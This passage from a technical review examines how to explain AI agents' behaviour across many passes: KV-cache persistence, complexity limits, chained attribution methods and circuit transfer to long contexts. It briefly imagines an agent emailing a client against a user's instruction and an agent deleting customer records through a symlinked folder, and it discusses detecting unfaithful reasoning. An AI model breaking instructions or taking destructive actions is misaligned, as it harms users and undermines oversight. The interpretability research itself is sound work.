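In the bottom row, the history can affect the next pass even when the visible context is the same. *KVEraser* (2026) explains that each token's cached state depends on everything before it, so deleting a passage does not remove its influence from the states of later tokens. Suppose an agent reads an out-of-date price, writes a paragraph of reasoning about it, and the scaffold then deletes the price. The states for that paragraph still reflect it. *Memory as a cache* (2026) notes that a standard system can remove a stale tool result exactly only by recomputing everything that follows, which takes a lot of compute when the run is long. *Budgeted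 KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts* (2026) studies how to use a limited amount of recomputation after a deletion, because the remaining states can still encode the removed passage.

*MEMENTO* (2026) measures how much information from hidden text can survive in a model's cached states. Its models write a summary of each block of reasoning, after which the software hides the block and keeps the summary's cached states. When the researchers discarded those states and recomputed them from the prompt and summaries alone, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, even though the summaries' wording was unchanged. Some of the drop may have occurred because the models had been trained only with the original states. Even so, an explanation based only on such a model's visible text would miss something that affects its answers.

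If the scaffold does recompute the cache, the remaining text once again determines the probabilities of the next token. This makes the next token easier to explain, since a short summary is easier to work with than 40,000 tokens of browsing. In theory, a good summary can also be enough for the model to continue a computation. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) studies models that periodically write a summary and continue from it alone. It shows that the text such a model needs at any one time can grow with the working memory a computation requires rather than with its running time. In the paper's Sudoku experiments, small models that wrote summaries solved very hard puzzles reliably, while models of the same size that kept all their text failed beyond a certain length.

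Summarising the context makes it harder to trace an agent's behaviour to earlier events. Suppose a user tells an agent at step 2 never to email clients. At step 20 the scaffold has the model summarise the run so far, and the summary omits the instruction. At step 25 the agent emails a client. A perfect circuit explanation of step 25 might trace the email to a to-do item in the summary, but it would not include the instruction, which is absent from that pass. To learn why the agent broke the instruction, researchers have to examine the passes that wrote the summary and find out why they omitted it. They also need a log of the run, since many different histories could have produced the same summary.

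### What one pass cannot compute

The argument has a more technical version in complexity theory, where researchers have proved limits on what a transformer (the kind of network language models use) can compute without writing intermediate tokens.

The key term is TC⁰, a class of problems that certain Boolean circuits can solve. These are networks of logic gates, and have nothing to do with the circuits of interpretability. A problem is in TC⁰ if there is a circuit for each input length n such that:

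- the number of layers of gates stays constant as n grows;
- the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n³;
- each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY (which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1) and can take any number of inputs.

(Kolaitis and Sengupta also require that a simple procedure can generate the circuits.) Such circuits can perform very many operations in parallel but only a fixed number of steps in sequence.

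A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the standard proof, which builds a small circuit for each operation in a layer and joins them. Because the number of layers is constant, the combined circuit has constant depth. The theorem assumes that the model's numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. With a constant number of bits, the model belongs to a smaller class, AC⁰, whose circuits lack MAJORITY gates.

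Tracking a series of swaps shows what this rules out. Take five letters in a row, A B C D E, and swap positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 1 and 3:

A B C D E → B A C D E → B E C D A → C E B D A

The order of the swaps matters. Performing the same three in reverse gives E C A D B. For a list of a thousand swaps, the obvious method takes a thousand steps, one after another. A faster method combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers stays fixed. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that this problem is provably outside AC⁰ and that researchers widely conjecture it to be outside TC⁰.

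Writing out intermediate tokens removes the difficulty. If the model writes down the new order after each swap, each line requires only one swap, which a fixed number of layers can handle. Li and colleagues prove more generally that a model that writes T intermediate tokens can compute anything a Boolean circuit with T gates can.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can solve more problems when it generates more tokens before answering. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can track a sequence of swaps of any length. With polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

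In their proof, the model imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. For each step, the model generates one token that records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The tape itself is never written out, so to find out what is in the current cell, the model adds up all the past moves to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote.

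Merrill and Sabharwal rely on an idealised form of attention and a modified normalisation step, but later work is closer to practice. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, extend the result to the softmax attention that real models use, adding a relative encoding of positions for the general case. Brösamle and Eckstein allow for rounding, but let the network's depth and width grow slowly with context length.

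The limits on a single pass concern inputs that grow without bound, and it's not obvious that they apply to inputs of ordinary length. Combining a million swaps in pairs takes only twenty rounds, and large models have dozens of layers. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) makes the same point about a related theorem. For the models he tested, the theorem guarantees failure only on prompts whose length is a number with more than 10³⁴ digits.

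In practice, though, models do much worse at serial problems without intermediate tokens. Li and colleagues found that transformers trained to compose permutations failed unless they were very deep or could write out the steps. Kurtulush tested three models on two sets of mathematics problems, and writing out the steps raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, went from 23% to 91% on grade-school word problems. On two multiple-choice tests of mostly factual knowledge, the gain was under 5 points. His "direct answer" condition allowed up to 64 tokens on the mathematics problems, so it wasn't strictly a single pass, but it left little room to write out steps.

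### From "cannot compute" to "cannot explain"

Even if a chain of passes computes what no single pass can, explanations of the single passes may still add up to an explanation of the chain.

The swap tracker is a counterexample. In each step, which takes one pass or a short group of passes, the model finds the latest order and the next swap, then writes the order with those two letters exchanged. An explanation of one step, plus the instruction to repeat it until the swaps run out, explains the whole run. This explanation meets the fit condition exactly, with the latest order and the number of swaps completed as the summary, and its length is the same for ten swaps as for a million. Yet if the standard conjecture is true, no fixed-depth transformer could track the swaps in a single pass for lists of every length.

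If anything, the theorems are examples of composition succeeding, because their proofs work step by step. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a pass can carry out one step of a Turing machine, and the result for t steps follows by chaining passes. Brösamle and Eckstein have written software that compiles a Turing machine into a working transformer, so its runs have a stepwise explanation by design.

These examples are hand-built. The theorems show that some setting of the weights can do the task, but Brösamle and Eckstein warn that this does not generally mean training will find it. A trained model might track swaps with a mix of shortcuts that differ from step to step. Complexity theory gives no reason to expect either answer, so the question has to be tested by experiment.

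The theorems do give a reason not to explain a chain by its last pass alone. When the swap tracker gives its final answer, it only has to copy a letter from the line above. A faithful circuit for that pass would show copying, and someone who studied only that circuit would not learn that the model had tracked any swaps.

A complete understanding of each step does not guarantee a faster way to predict a long run than simulating it. Turing showed that no general procedure can tell, for every machine and input, whether the machine will ever stop, even though the rule for each step may fit on a page. This limit applies to every kind of explanation, including those in terms of goals or plans, so it is no special reason to reject circuit explanations.

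Levy and colleagues raise a different worry, that a model may not use its written words in their ordinary sense. They imagine a program that computes Catalan numbers, adding 10 to every number it writes and subtracting 10 from every number it reads. Its output, 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, would baffle a reader, but the program would still work. This is a good reason not to trust the transcript as an explanation, and to look inside the passes, since circuit analysis could reveal a circuit that subtracts 10 from its inputs.

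### The environment as an outside cause

The outcome of a run can depend on facts that don't affect the model's activations. Two copies of an agent, with identical contexts and random draws, might issue the same command to empty a temporary folder. On one machine the folder contains scratch files. On the other, somebody has set up the folder as a link to a company's customer records, so the command deletes those records. The command prints nothing when it succeeds, so both agents receive the same empty observation, report that the task is complete and stop, with identical activations throughout.

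The environment caused the different outcomes in these runs. The agents' internals were the same, so no explanation of them could distinguish the runs.

A defender of circuit explanations can reasonably reply that an explanation of the agent may take the environment's responses as given, just as an account of how somebody played a game of chess takes the opponent's moves as given. Such an explanation covers what the agent does if it receives this observation and what it would do if it received another. That is enough to answer many questions about agents, such as whether the agent checked what the folder contained before emptying it and, if not, why. But explaining why the records are gone also requires a fact about the link.

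The reply works less well when the agent has partly caused the environment's responses. An agent might save a plan to a file at step 5, lose it from its context when the scaffold summarises the run at step 20, and open the file again at step 30. Between steps 20 and 30, the plan exists only on disk. The context still determines the probabilities of the agent's next token, but not what the agent will find in the file. An account that takes the observation at step 30 as given would be accurate about every pass, but would treat the agent's own plan as external input.

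## Following influence through the tokens a model has generated

If an answer depends on a line of reasoning that the model wrote 200 tokens earlier, a circuit explanation traces the answer only to that line. Several methods go further back, tracing what that line depended on, and so on until they reach the prompt. These are the most literal attempts to chain explanations of single passes.

Most methods for tracing influence through generated tokens use input attribution, which scores each earlier token by how much it mattered to a later one. Circuit attribution identifies the internal computation that used those tokens. For the Dallas prompt, input attribution might give high scores to "Dallas" and "capital", but only the circuit includes the intermediate step, Texas.

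### Multiplying weights along paths

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* introduces a method called CAGE, which builds a graph whose nodes are tokens. (Ameisen and colleagues use the same name, attribution graph, for a graph of features inside one pass.) It works as follows:

1. For every generated token, an existing attribution method scores all the earlier tokens, both those in the prompt and those the model wrote. One such method deletes a piece of earlier text and measures how far the probability of the later text falls.
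2. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides the others by their sum, so that the weights into each generated token add up to 1.
3. It multiplies the weights along every path from the answer back to a prompt token, then adds up the products.

As a made-up example, suppose an agent is deciding whether to book a flight. The prompt contains a fare rule and a request for a low price. The agent first writes "refundable" and then "book". The word "book" has a weight of 0.1 on the fare rule, 0.3 on the price request and 0.6 on "refundable". The word "refundable" has a weight of 0.8 on the fare rule and 0.2 on the price request. The totals are

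fare rule: 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58

price request: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42

An attribution that ignores indirect paths gives the fare rule 0.1 and the price request 0.3, so it ranks them the wrong way round.

With thousands of tokens, matrix algebra does the bookkeeping. If A holds all the weights, then A² holds the products along paths with two links, A³ those with three, and the total is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

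where I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because every link leads to an earlier token. The totals for the prompt tokens also add up to 1. We can picture this as a random walk backwards from the answer, which moves to each earlier token with a probability equal to its weight and stops at the prompt. The fare rule's 0.58 is the share of walks that end there.

The paper tests CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five attribution methods and three sets of problems. The main test deletes prompt sentences, starting with the highest-scoring, and measures how quickly the original output becomes improbable. CAGE beat the version that ignores indirect paths in all 120 comparisons, with average improvements of 11% to 16%. Some margins were tiny, such as a score of 0.184 against 0.185.

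Another test added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems, then measured the fraction of relevant sentences that received a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons and improved the score by 40% on average, but the scores remained low. With the deletion-based attribution method on the smallest Llama model, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.42, so more than half of the relevant sentences still received too much or too little credit.

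All of this work treated whole sentences as the unit of analysis and used short texts. The paper gives no maximum length, but one of its example questions has 146 words.

### Longer chains of reasoning

Indirect paths matter more as the reasoning gets longer. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied a standard attribution method to a retrieval task. The method assigned about 80% of the credit for the answer to the model's own reasoning, and over 90% when the reasoning was longer. As a result, the share of relevant input tokens in the method's top-ranked tenth fell from 26% to under 10% once the model reasoned at length.

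Following every path token by token is slow, so Pan and colleagues built a faster approximation called FlashTrace. In an attention layer, the contribution of source token j to a later token i is an attention weight times a vector that depends only on j, so FlashTrace can add up the attention weights from a whole span of later tokens and compute each vector once. It first attributes the answer to all earlier tokens, which gives each reasoning token a score. It then treats the reasoning as a single target, with each token weighted by its score, and attributes that target to everything before the reasoning. In the flight example this again gives 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8.

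The longest span in the main speed comparison had 5,000 tokens, and a figure caption mentions 10,000. FlashTrace took under 20 seconds on 5,000 tokens, while the fastest alternative took more than 38 minutes. The comparison doesn't show that the scores are accurate at that length.

On multi-step questions, FlashTrace's approximation did worse than a full token-by-token calculation, with a deletion score of 0.128 compared with 0.116 (lower is better). FlashTrace also makes only one recursive hop by default, and it drops any credit still on the reasoning tokens after that hop. If 90% of the credit stayed on the reasoning at each hop, only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, would reach the input. Pan and colleagues report that one hop is often enough. That may be true of their tasks, but it seems unlikely for an agent that builds on its own work over fifty steps.

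Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, avoid this limit by adding up all the forward paths with a matrix formula like CAGE's. Their method, VTRACE, is for vision-language models, which read images as well as text. In one example, the evidence for an answer is a police officer's cap in an image divided into 176 patches. Direct attribution ranks the cap 164th, and following only the strongest path ranks it 51st. Adding up all the paths, through words such as "wearing" and "badge", ranks it 2nd.

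VTRACE also multiplies each link by a constant, which can make longer paths count for less. If this constant were 0.5 in the flight example, the fare rule would score 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17 and the price request 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18, so the price request would again score higher. The model's computation doesn't determine how much a longer path should count.

It isn't clear that following paths is necessary. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores the entire response, including the reasoning, with the original prompt and again with some of the prompt masked. It then divides the difference in log-probability among the masked words. Because the score covers the reasoning, a prompt word gets credit for influencing it without the method following any paths. Words that made the response less likely get negative scores.

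On the examples that Pan and colleagues released, DeltaTrace had a better deletion score than FlashTrace on 10 of 13 tasks with one model. On a set of mathematics problems, DeltaTrace scored 0.232 and FlashTrace scored 0.349. The test suits DeltaTrace because it masks prompt words and rescores the same response, so it measures something close to the quantity that DeltaTrace divides up.

The comparison also casts some doubt on the benefits of recursion. On a task of following chains of variable assignments, Pan and colleagues found that FlashTrace recovered 51% to 76% of the relevant tokens, while no other method exceeded 26%. Liang and colleagues reran the task with different rules about which tokens count and how many a method may select. FlashTrace, now with three hops, averaged 77%, and two methods without recursive hops averaged 79%. Because FlashTrace's advantage depends so heavily on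 the scoring rules, it is weak evidence that the recursion has captured how the model reasons.

### From tokens to circuits

Token attributions chain easily because they all have the same form, a set of weights over earlier tokens. The output of one account is the input of the next, as the fit condition requires. But they chain this way by leaving out how the model computes each token. Two models could have the same attribution weights on the same words even if one adds two numbers and the other has memorised the answer.

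In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) use circuits to try to detect written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Tracing a circuit for every token would take too much computation, so they choose a few tokens in each sentence. They discard the tokens the model was most certain about, replace each remaining candidate with an alternative, and let the model finish the sentence again. They prioritise tokens whose replacement changes the sentence's meaning or the model's next predictions, then trace one small circuit per sentence, ending at the last selected token.

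This is a practical way to choose which tokens to build graphs for. It cut the number of traced tokens by 62% to 69%. An earlier method that traces circuits at every token ran out of memory on two of the four datasets.

How Shen and colleagues join the circuits is less convincing as a test of composition. A neural network compresses each circuit into a vector. The researchers link each sentence to the next and add links between sentences whose vectors are similar. These links do not represent traced influence. If sentence 2 introduces a number that sentence 7 uses, the graph contains a strong link between them only if their circuits happen to have similar vectors. As described in the paper, the tracing step takes the question and the current sentence as input, without the sentences in between.

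Finally, they build a second graph from the model's internal representations of the same sentences, and flag the reasoning as unfaithful if the two graphs are far apart. With Llama-3.1-8B, the method agreed with human labels in 69% to 78% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 53% to 74% for a language model used as a judge. The paper doesn't give the length of the reasoning it traced. These results support using the method to detect unfaithful reasoning, but a classifier can be accurate even if its graph doesn't correctly show how one sentence led to another.

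Attribution graphs could in principle be joined more directly, because the token that one graph outputs is an input to later graphs. Researchers could connect the circuit that made "refundable" likely to the circuit that used "refundable" to choose "book". This chain would contain computations as well as words, but it would still need a graph for every important token and would still leave out the random draw that selects each token.

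### Attributing an agent's action

For agents, the natural units are steps, messages and tool results. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, start with a recorded run and an action they want to explain. They reveal the history to the model one component at a time and, after each component Cᵢ, measure the log-probability of that action. The component's score is the increase:

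gᵢ = log P(action | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log P(action | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁)

They then score the individual sentences within the highest-scoring components. A sentence scores highly if removing it makes the action less likely and the sentence alone makes the action likely.

In one case, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The highest score goes to an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop had saved money and brought in extra income. That message is a plausible explanation for the recommendation, and someone who read only the recommendation might miss it. But the evidence is limited to eight runs that the researchers constructed, all with Llama-3.1-70B.

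The scores add up to the total change in log-probability by construction, but how that total is divided depends on the order of events. If a user states a rule twice, the first statement will tend to get most of the credit. The method also traces influence back only one step. If the agent thinks "I should issue a refund" just before issuing one, the thought may well get a high score, and researchers would have to run the method again on the thought to learn what prompted it.

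*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) automates that repetition. The method finds the turns most relevant to a statement, then the turns most relevant to those, and continues until it reaches the user or the system instructions. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that their insurance will provide a full refund. Ordinary attribution points to the preceding tool result, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance eligibility. The recursive version traces the statement to an earlier decision about eligibility, then to the customer's health problem and a booking record, and from the record to the user ID the agent used to look it up.

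Tang and colleagues tested this on 685 conversations. Conversations in the longer set averaged 27 turns. The longest chain of dependence had 17 links, but the method follows at most 8 by default. The methods found between 11% and 38% of the original sources without recursion, and between 82% and 94% with it. Language models produced the reference answers, and humans checked a small sample.

These chains describe where the information in a transcript came from, but not necessarily how the agent used it. GPT-4.1 produced the conversations in the longer set, but Tang and colleagues computed the attributions with other, open-weight models. The method works about as well when the same model writes the conversations and computes the attributions. This helps with auditing closed models, but it also suggests that much of what the method recovers is in the text and does not depend on the mechanisms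 of the model that wrote it.

The method traces influence through the environment using a rule that links each tool result to the agent's request for it. This rule only partly covers cases in which an agent influences its own later observations. For the agent that saved its plan to a file and reopened it later, the rule links the plan to the command that opened the file, but not to the command that wrote the file.

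### When a product of weights is a causal effect

The sum 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 can equal the exact causal effect of the fare rule on booking. Suppose the agent always writes either "refundable" or "non-refundable". It writes "refundable" in 90% of runs if the rule is in the prompt, and in 10% if it isn't. Writing "refundable" raises the chance of booking by 60 percentage points, and the rule itself adds another 10 points whichever word the agent writes. If the chance of booking is 5% without the rule or the word "refundable", then the overall chance is 69% with the rule in the prompt and 11% without it. Deleting the rule therefore lowers the chance of booking by 58 points, which matches the sum.

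But the weights in these methods don't measure such differences in probability. CAGE scales the weights into each generated token to add up to 1, even if the model would have written that token whatever the prompt said. A weight of 0.8 may therefore be 80% of a large influence or 80% of almost none. Without this normalisation, the totals can explode as they pass along many paths. Negative weights make the totals flip sign from one link to the next, so CAGE sets them to zero. A warning against booking then gets the same weight as an irrelevant remark.

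Additivity is also a strong assumption. If the agent books a flight only when it is both refundable and cheap, deleting either fact prevents the booking. A fair split gives each fact half the credit, which wrongly suggests that deleting one would leave half the effect. DeltaTrace's scores add up exactly because it divides the effect of two simultaneous changes equally between them, which is a reasonable convention but not a fact about the model.

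Multiplying along a path also assumes that the generated word can change slightly. A small change in a number can pass smoothly from one calculation to the next, but the agent either writes "refundable" or writes something else. A slight change to the prompt will leave the word unchanged in most runs and change it in a few, which then continue differently. The product can be correct as an average over many runs without describing any single run.

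For agents, the most serious omission is the words that the model did not write. Suppose that, without the fare rule, the agent writes "unclear" instead of "non-refundable" in 90% of runs and "refundable" in the other 10%. When it writes "unclear", it looks up the conditions on the airline's website and books in 60% of those runs. The overall chance of booking without the rule is then 60.5%, so deleting the rule lowers the chance by 8.5 points rather than 58. Yet the recorded run, with the rule in the prompt and "refundable" in the reasoning, could be identical in both cases, and so could every weight that the methods compute from it.

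The deletion tests would not reveal the difference either, because they keep the recorded response fixed. Researchers delete the fare rule, leave "refundable" in place, and measure how improbable the recorded response has become. To learn whether the agent would still have booked the flight, they have to let it regenerate the rest of the run.

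## Whether circuits found on short prompts still operate in long contexts

An agent that regenerates the rest of a run soon reaches contexts that nobody has studied. A chained explanation applies in those contexts only if the circuits it relies on still operate there, and researchers found most of the well-known circuits on prompts of a sentence or two.

Suppose researchers have found a circuit that copies a file name from a short prompt into a command. Forty thousand tokens into a run, it could let them down in three ways, each of which needs its own test:

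- The circuit is no longer active. The attention heads that used to pick out the file name now attend to something else. Researchers can detect this by recording activations and attention patterns in the long context.
- The circuit is active, but another route produces the behaviour. The heads still attend to the file name, while the model actually takes the name from a later summary. Recordings would look normal. Researchers have to disable the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives, then run the circuit with everything else disabled and see whether it is enough.
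- The features have changed meaning. A feature labelled "safe to edit" still drives the action, but it now responds to any file that the user has mentioned. Researchers have to check the label against cases with known answers in the long context, and check that steering still pushes behaviour in the same direction.

### Different wordings of one task

Changing the wording of a short prompt can be enough to cause trouble. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, took four standard tasks and wrote 32 variants of them, which differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. One task lists several objects and the box that each is in, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model must then name the object in a particular box. For each variant they found a circuit using 600 prompts, then tested it on 200 prompts from another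 variant of the same task. They scored faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(baseline)) / (m(full model) − m(baseline))

where m is the model's preference for the right answer over a particular wrong one, and the baseline takes its activations from a prompt with a different answer. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 is no better than the baseline.

The comparison covered 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. Each pair allows two transfers, one in each direction, and 172 of the 272 transfers (63%) succeeded. A transfer counted as a failure if the shortfall was larger than sampling noise, so some failures are small.

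For the box task in Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer weakened steadily as the positions moved apart. This is discouraging if we want to apply the circuit to an agent, whose context may mention hundreds of objects. But circuits for continuing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions in all nine pairs, so some mechanisms seem to be general.

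When a circuit fails to transfer to long contexts, the cause may be a faulty search for the circuit rather than a change in the model's mechanism. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single prompt. In an example with GPT-2 Small, the circuit they found from the prompt itself failed to reproduce the model's answer, while circuits found from paraphrases of that prompt succeeded. The failed circuit was found and tested on the same prompt, so the search must have missed the mechanism the model used.

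They also found that the usual faithfulness score, which divides by the full model's margin over the baseline, becomes unstable when that margin is small. On one multiple-choice question, a circuit scored 2.15 because the margin was only about 0.12. Rai and colleagues averaged over hundreds of prompts, which makes both problems less serious, and noise would not easily explain the steady decline with distance in the box task. But someone who tests a circuit on a single step of a single agent run cannot average this way.

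Searching on a more varied set of prompts can produce a circuit that works across them, but that circuit may combine separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched on an equal mixture of addition and box problems. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box problems, and the circuit for box problems scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on box problems, but 98% of its connections already belonged to one or both of the separate circuits, so the search had apparently bundled two mechanisms together. The same method could probably find a circuit that is faithful across an agent's whole run but consists of dozens of mechanisms, and researchers would still have to work out which one operates at which step.

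### Answering from context and from memory

An agent often gives the same answer for different reasons at different steps. For example, it may name a program's port at step 2 because it remembers the default from training, and give the same number at step 20 because it has read the configuration file.

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, found that models use largely different components to answer from a passage than to answer from memory. They wrote short passages to go with factual questions, then altered the passages in one of two ways. To make the model answer from the passage, they replaced the true answer with a similar one, so that the Space Needle stood in New York rather than Seattle. To make it answer from memory, they replaced the answer with something meaningless, such as a dash. They then patched in activations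 from a run on unrelated text and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell.

When the model answered from the passage, patching about 10 attention heads reduced the average probability of its answer to below 5%. When it answered from memory, a comparable effect required patching more than 30 heads, and the MLP layers mattered more. The most important heads for the two kinds of answer overlapped little. Some of the difference may come from the dashes in the damaged passage, which make it unusual text, but the pattern was similar in Vicuna-7B, Phi-3 and Llama-3-8B.

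They also found that a circuit component can be active while another route produces the answer. A few of the heads involved in answering from the passage attend strongly to the part that contains the answer, and they still did so when the model answered from memory instead. Someone who looked only at these heads' attention patterns would wrongly conclude that the model had used the passage.

### From one example to eighteen

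Experiments on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, come closer to testing the effect of length. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) studied prompts such as a list of countries and their capitals, ending with a country whose capital the model must supply. They treated each word or separator as a node and examined which nodes need to pass information to which others. To test a circuit, they replaced the activations passed along every connection outside it with activations from a prompt of random words.

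In the simplest circuit they considered, information flows from each country to its own capital, and from the capitals to the final position, where the model answers. This circuit was enough for some tasks, but for others they had to add connections between examples. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma-2 2B and of the circuit they chose for three of the five tasks.

| Number of examples | Capitals: model | Capitals: circuit | Capitalising words: model | Capitalising words: circuit | Past tense: model | Past tense: circuit |
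|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 46% | 39% | 54% | 62% | 31% |
| 3 | 90% | 79% | 97% | 89% | 96% | 93% |
| 5 | 85% | 66% | 80% | 74% | 93% | 75% |
| 7 | 88% | 74% | 98% | 91% | 96% | 89% |
| 10 | 88% | 80% | 99% | 97% | 99% | 94% |

The circuits did no worse on prompts with ten examples than on prompts with three. Bakalova and colleagues chose the circuits for their accuracy at those two lengths, so prompts with five and seven examples are a better test. The circuits did somewhat worse on these, particularly at five, but still recovered between 78% and 93% of the model's accuracy. Each task had 100 test prompts, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

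The content of the examples mattered more than their number. Some English verbs, such as "put", have the same present and past tense, so an example that uses one could also be read as an instruction to copy the word. When seven of the ten examples were of this kind, the full model still got 95% right, but the simplest circuit fell from 93% to 56% and the chosen circuit got only 68%. The researchers had to add several more kinds of connection to get back to about 90%.

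*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) explains a similar ability in more detail. It studies prompts that label sentences with arbitrary words, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after complaints. According to the paper, middle layers store each sentence's type at its label. About ninety "reader" heads in later layers then find the labels whose type matches the new sentence and copy them.

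These heads can also be inactive. If no label in the prompt has appeared twice, the readers put much of their attention on the first token, where there is nothing useful to copy. One head in Qwen3-4B put 91% of its attention there. Once labels repeat, the same head is a normal part of the circuit, so whether it operates depends on a property of the whole prompt.

Gao and Gao also tried to predict how much attention each head pays to the matching labels. If n of the N labels match, their formula comes to

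m = n·exp(L) / (n·exp(L) + (N − n) + K)

where L is how strongly the head favours a matching label and K covers attention to everything else. They estimated L and K for each head from prompts with twelve examples. The estimates carried over fairly well to prompts with only one matching label, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

With eighteen examples, the median errors rose to 0.15 and 0.13, and the formula overestimated the attention for more than nine heads in ten. Each head divided a nearly fixed amount of attention among the matching labels, whereas the formula predicts that the total grows with the number of labels. One head, for example, gave 18% of its attention to six matching labels and 19% to nine. So the formula was accurate at one length but not on prompts 50% longer, though nothing in this test suggests that other heads had taken over. A circuit's components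 may well change less with prompt length than the numerical relationships that describe them.

All of these prompts are far shorter than an agent's context. A list of ten countries and their capitals takes up a few lines, while the made-up agent run of 50 steps added 49,000 tokens.

Agent contexts are also irregular, which makes it harder to find circuits in them. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that automatic methods usually add up a connection's importance over every position in the prompt. A connection that helps at one position and hurts at another can appear to do nothing, and a connection with a slight effect everywhere can outrank one with a large effect in a single place. In GPT-2 Small, each problem changed about 17% of the top 1% of connections, compared with about 4% when the researchers changed only the sample of prompts.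 Both problems would presumably get worse with more positions.

Haklay and colleagues score positions separately and match them across examples by role. The word "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" has the role of subject, as "Black Plague" would in another sentence, even though the two have different numbers of tokens. A language model can assign these roles automatically, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels. For an agent, the roles might be "user's request", "tool result" and "earlier plan". But Haklay and colleagues assume that the roles come in the same order in every example, and an agent may plan before it calls a tool in one run and afterwards in the next.

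### Retrieval in long documents

The most direct evidence on long inputs concerns one type of component, retrieval heads, which are attention heads that copy information from earlier in the context. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes the usual way of finding them. Researchers insert a "needle", such as an unusual fact, into a long, irrelevant document, then ask the model about it. They credit a head for each word of the needle that the model writes while the head's strongest attention is on that word in the document. They classify heads with enough credit over many tests as retrieval heads.

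*DySCO* (2026) reports that retrieval heads typically make up less than 5% of a model's heads. It uses a variant that selects heads by how much attention they pay from the question to the relevant context, and reports that these heads generalise well across subject areas and demanding long-context tasks. This is evidence that a component identified on one set of long inputs keeps doing a recognisable job on others.

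Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, found that the heads doing the retrieval change from one token to the next. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads were retrieving at any one token, but 238 did so at some point. When the researchers disabled the heads that were retrieving at each token, the model mostly failed to find the needle. Disabling the same number of heads from a fixed list of the usual retrieval heads did much less damage. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the changing set, because a head enters that set only by attending to the word the model is about to write.

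When Lin and colleagues extended their fixed list from 20 heads to 100, it included nearly all the active heads, although they conclude that the longer list would still miss most of them. Their overlap measure, which divides the number of heads that two sets share by the number that appear in either, fell from 0.35 to 0.12. But it has to fall when one set grows so much larger than the other. With 13 active heads and a list of 100, it cannot exceed 0.13, so 0.12 is close to the maximum.

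This result is more favourable to composition than the paper's title suggests. A description of retrieval at one token would name the wrong heads for the next, but the heads used across tokens come from a stable pool of about a tenth of the model's heads. Which of them are active also seems to follow some pattern, since a small network could identify about 80% of the heads retrieving at a given token from the model's final activations at that token. An explanation that described the pool and a rule for which heads are active could therefore cover many tokens without getting longer with each one.

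Retrieval is only one part of what an agent does with its context. Knowing which heads copied a file name doesn't explain why the model looked for that file or what it did with the name. How well a model retrieves may also depend on more than its attention heads. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compares models with fewer, wider heads to models with more, narrower ones. The models with wider heads retrieved better from long contexts, and the paper associates part of the gain with how the embeddings and MLPs adapted during further training on long texts, not with changes in attention alone.

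None of these studies tests a complete circuit deep in an agent's context, which mixes instructions, tool results and the agent's own earlier reasoning. They test whole circuits on short prompts and only a component on long inputs.

### A direction that reverses during a conversation

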